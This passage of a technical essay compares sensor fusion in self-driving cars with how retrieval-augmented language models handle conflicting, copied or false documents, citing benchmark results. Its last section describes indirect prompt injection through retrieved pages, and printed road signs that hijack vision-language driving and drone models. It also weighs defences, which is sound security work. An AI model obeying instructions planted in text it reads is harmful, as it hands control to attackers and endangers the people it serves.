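Each decision raises the log-odds of the winning claim by 0.8 and lowers those of the losing claim by the same amount. If both claims start at 50%, one decision moves them to 69% and 31%, and a second decision for the same claim moves them to 83% and 17%. ArbGraph discards claims below 30%, so a claim that starts at 50% has to lose twice before it is discarded.

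With the small model Qwen3-4B, ArbGraph's long answers contained 83.3% of the expected facts, compared with 79.2% for the best alternative and 63.5% for ordinary retrieval. On a second benchmark, the share of unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 51.4% with ordinary retrieval to 33.3% with ArbGraph. Niu and colleagues checked 50 of ArbGraph's decisions between claims and found 48 correct, which is consistent with a true accuracy from 86% to over 99%. The documents came from Wikipedia, so these results are better evidence of how ArbGraph handles confusing or irrelevant text than of how it handles deliberate lies.

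The right way to settle a contradiction depends on its type. A question about vitamin D might return a 2010 guideline of 400 units a day and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800, and both documents may have been right when published. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, sort contradictions into three types:

- For factual conflicts, the system ranks the sources by authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency.
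- For differences over time, it prefers the newest document.
- For differences of opinion, it presents each view with its source.

On three test sets, ConflictRAG gave 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points more correct answers than the best alternative. A language model graded the answers and seemed to favour ConflictRAG's format. After Wang and colleagues removed the notes about conflicts, the advantage fell to between 3.1 and 3.7 points. Sorting by type added 7.9 points on one test set, even though the system identified the type correctly only 74% of the time.

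An attacker could exploit a language model's preference for new documents by putting today's date on a false page, just as an insider can put a new time stamp on old data.

### Copied claims

Many web pages repeat one original report. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. They and an AI assistant labelled 150 of the matched pairs. News agency stories accounted for 52, outlets with the same owner for 40, and licensed content for 22. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages. The true share of copied articles could still be higher, because many articles' matches were not in the sample and the search could not detect thorough rewrites.

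They then showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no knowledge of their own to rely on. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim as true.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
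| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies of a report affected the two smaller models like independent confirmations, and a note about the shared source made no significant difference. The increase in acceptance for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, and the note stopped it from accepting any of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted most claims after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance only a little. All four models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

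With ten copies, acceptance fell back to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4, so more reports did not always raise acceptance. Acceptance also depended on the names of the outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

A system can avoid double counting by showing the model only one report from each group of copies, much as covariance intersection gives two copies of a measurement no more weight than one. Metales and colleagues tested this filtering on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims. It reduced the share of lies that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for direct copies, 14% for reworded copies, and 34% for reworded copies with invented details. It also reduced the share of true claims accepted, by 2.4 percentage points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama.

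The method depends on finding the copies. Comparing wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. A second test checks for people, places and organisations that the earlier article did not mention. It separated machine rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but identified only 17% of the articles that journalists had derived from the same source. Neither test detects outlets that agree on a lie and write it up separately.

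Copies seem to matter less when the model only has to find an answer and no document disagrees. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked small models 1,900 questions about fictional events and gave them up to five documents that each supported the correct answer. Exact copies and machine paraphrases did not significantly improve accuracy, but documents of different kinds, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, improved it by 17% to 47%.

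Ross and colleagues tested whether a model could find an answer in reliable text, while Metales and colleagues tested whether it would accept a doubtful claim. There is therefore reason to show the model varied documents, but the system should count how many independent origins they have. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every lie that came in three wordings, yet varied wording is poor evidence of independence because an attacker can easily produce new wordings with a language model.

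### Trained knowledge as the model's own sensor

A car can check a third party's report against its own lidar, but a language model can check a document only against what it learned in training, which is more useful for some questions than others. Li and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly with and without documents.

| Question set | No documents | Five documents |
|---|---|---|
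| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 58% | 72% |
| Natural Questions (real Google searches) | 30% | 55% |
| PopQA (less well-known facts) | 26% | 51% |
| DRQA (invented company facts) | 0% | 18% |

Knowledge from training can protect a model from false reports. Metales and colleagues also tested claims that contradicted facts the models might already have learned. Some claims were lies, and others were accurate updates to facts that had changed.

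| Model | Type of claim | No report | Three copies | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4 | Lie | 7% | 24% | 25% |
| phi4 | True update | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lie | 6% | 31% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | True update | 6% | 39% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lie | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | True update | 6% | 11% | 41% |

The models resisted these lies much better than lies about invented people, but they resisted true updates almost as strongly. These lies and true updates both contradict what the models learned, so contradiction alone cannot distinguish them. The car had the same problem with a tight gate, which rejected most of the reports that could have corrected the car's 4 m error.

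ConflictRAG has the model answer once without documents and once with them, and uses the documents if the answers disagree. In a test of 100 cases, it identified such disagreements with 81% accuracy. Always preferring the documents lets the model's answers reflect changes in the world, but leaves no protection against a false document. A better rule would depend on the question. A new report about who runs a company should get more weight against the model's memory than one about the boiling point of water.

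A model's trained knowledge may not be independent of the documents it retrieves either. Models learn from the web, so a model may learn a false claim in training and later retrieve a page containing the same claim. The agreement would look like confirmation, as when a car receives its own estimate back from another vehicle. Metales and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which repeating false claims during further training changed many of a model's beliefs.

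### What the methods lose when reports are text

The car can compare positions by converting them into one coordinate system and subtracting. Text has no common coordinates, so a program first has to decide whether two statements concern the same thing. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the question was how the United States is related to the East Asia Summit. One document gave 2011 as the year the United States joined, and another reported that the president skipped a meeting in 2017. Ordinary retrieval treated these statements as conflicting and produced the wrong answer, that the country was not a member. Another retrieved document was about the Emergency Alert System, which is also abbreviated EAS.

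Most claims in text also have no physical limits to check them against. A car cannot brake at 30 m/s², so a receiver can reject a report of such braking without knowing anything about the sender. A few claims in text allow similar checks. For example, percentages of a whole should add up to 100, and a contract's signing date should be later than the signer's date of birth. But a false sales figure or medical claim can be consistent with itself and with everything else on the page.

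The gate and the weighted average both need a variance, which documents rarely provide. Even when a page gives a margin of error, it covers errors in the measurement, not the chance that the author made the measurement up. In RA-RAG, a reliability of 0.9 means that 90% of answers matched a vote, and DCCD's ratings describe the model's response to a text. Neither is a measured probability that a claim is true. A developer would have to compare such a number with known answers and correct it before using it in a decision rule like the car's.

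For a language model, feedback about whether a claim is true is slow and often never arrives. If a stranger reports a vehicle 46 m from the crossing point, the vehicle should appear within seconds, and the car can then update the stranger's record. A claim about next year's profits takes a year to check, and a claim about a private meeting may never be checked. User feedback is quicker, but a user who marks an answer as helpful may not know whether it is true. Agreement between sources therefore matters more for a language model than for a car, but it is also easier to fake, because a new website costs far less than a second car with valid credentials.

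The cap on one source's influence carries over to language models, because setting it requires only the probability that the source is lying. The system has to apply one cap to everything from the same origin, not a separate cap to each page.

### When a report contains an instruction

In the systems discussed so far, a false report could do harm only by changing the system's estimate of the world. Text can also contain instructions. A retrieved page might include an instruction to ignore all other sources, and a language model may follow it because the page and the user's request reach the model as one stream of text. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

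The same thing can happen through a camera. The CHAI (command hijacking against embodied AI) experiments used vision-language models, which process images and text together, to control simulated and real vehicles. Printed signs redirected driving and drone models, and the attack succeeded 81.8% of the time on DriveLM, a vision-language driving system. A conventional detector would treat such a sign as another roadside object. Because a printed sign needs no certificate, the checks on signed messages don't apply to it.

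Lowering a source's weight gives little protection if a language model obeys instructions in the source's text. At the junction, the stranger's report raised the probability of a hidden vehicle to only 13%, and the car chose its speed based on that figure. If the stranger instead sent the words "stop now" and the car's language model obeyed, the 13% would not affect the decision. The cap on a source's influence would not help either, because it only limits how far a report can change a probability.

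Ranking has the same weakness, since a low-ranked document can still reach the model. Even in Li and Chen's tests, 4% to 23% of the top five documents were contradictory, or from about one for every five questions to more than one per question. A false figure in one of five documents might be outvoted by the other four, but a single instruction could still do harm if the model follows it.

A statement's credibility, meaning how likely it is to be true, is separate from its sender's authority to direct the system. A weather service can be almost always right about rain and still have no authority over where the car goes. A passenger can choose the destination even if their factual claims are unreliable.

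| Message | Effect on the car's estimate | Authority over the car |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger asks to go to the station | None | Sets the destination |
| A stop sign stands where the map shows one | Confirms the junction's layout | Traffic law requires the car to stop |
| The stranger reports a vehicle at 46 m | Raises the probability of a vehicle | None |
| The stranger's software asks the car to give way | Weak evidence of what the stranger plans | The car may agree if its own rules allow it |
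| A printed board tells the car to leave the road | Almost none | None |

A car cannot simply ignore written instructions, because it has to obey genuine stop signs and reject fakes. Judging a road sign's credibility therefore means judging whether a legitimate authority issued the instruction. Designers can limit the damage from mistakes by restricting what each channel may ask for. For example, a sign may make the car stop or slow down, but may not change its destination or switch off its collision checks. An attacker could still hold up traffic with a fake stop sign, as someone can with human drivers.

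Messages between AI agents are harder to sort because one message can mix several kinds of content. Suppose another car's agent writes, "Vehicle approaching from your left, so let me go first." The first half is a report, which the receiving car can weigh like any other. The second half is a request, and the sender gains if the receiving car believes the report. The receiving car should use the report to update its estimate and decide on the request by its own priority rules.

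Relaying adds a further risk. If a roadside agent summarises a stranger's message and passes it on, the car may treat the stranger's instruction as the agent's own. The instruction then gains undue authority, just as a copied measurement gains undue weight when it has lost its origin. Every summary must therefore keep the origin attached, and the car should give a relayed instruction no more authority than its original sender had.

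One common defence adds labels or warnings that tell the model where a piece of text came from or how to treat it, but this works only if the model follows them. Metales and colleagues tested a similar warning, a note that the reports shared a source, although it concerned the credibility of copies and not hostile instructions. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped accepting the copied claims altogether, and even it accepted 36% of the lies when the reports were worded differently and the note called them rewrites of one story. Li and Chen found that adding trust scores to the prompt did not help unless the scores were informative. A warning may reduce the risk, but these results don't support relying on it alone.

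Separating the model that reads outside text from the program that chooses actions gives stronger protection. The model has no tools and can return only a fixed set of values, such as an object type, a distance and a time. The program decides what to do with those values and never sees the original text. An instruction hidden in the text can then corrupt the values but cannot directly start an action. RA-RAG already does part of this. Its model reads each source separately and the system combines only the answers, so a malicious page should corrupt only one source's vote. However, Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with false facts, not with instructions.

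This separation works well for the junction, where a report fits into a few numbers. It works less well for a model that summarises contracts or replies to emails, because the model returns free text, which can carry an instruction to the next program. The separation also lets a false distance through unchanged, so the car still needs the gate, the variance floor and the cap to limit how far that distance can change the estimate.
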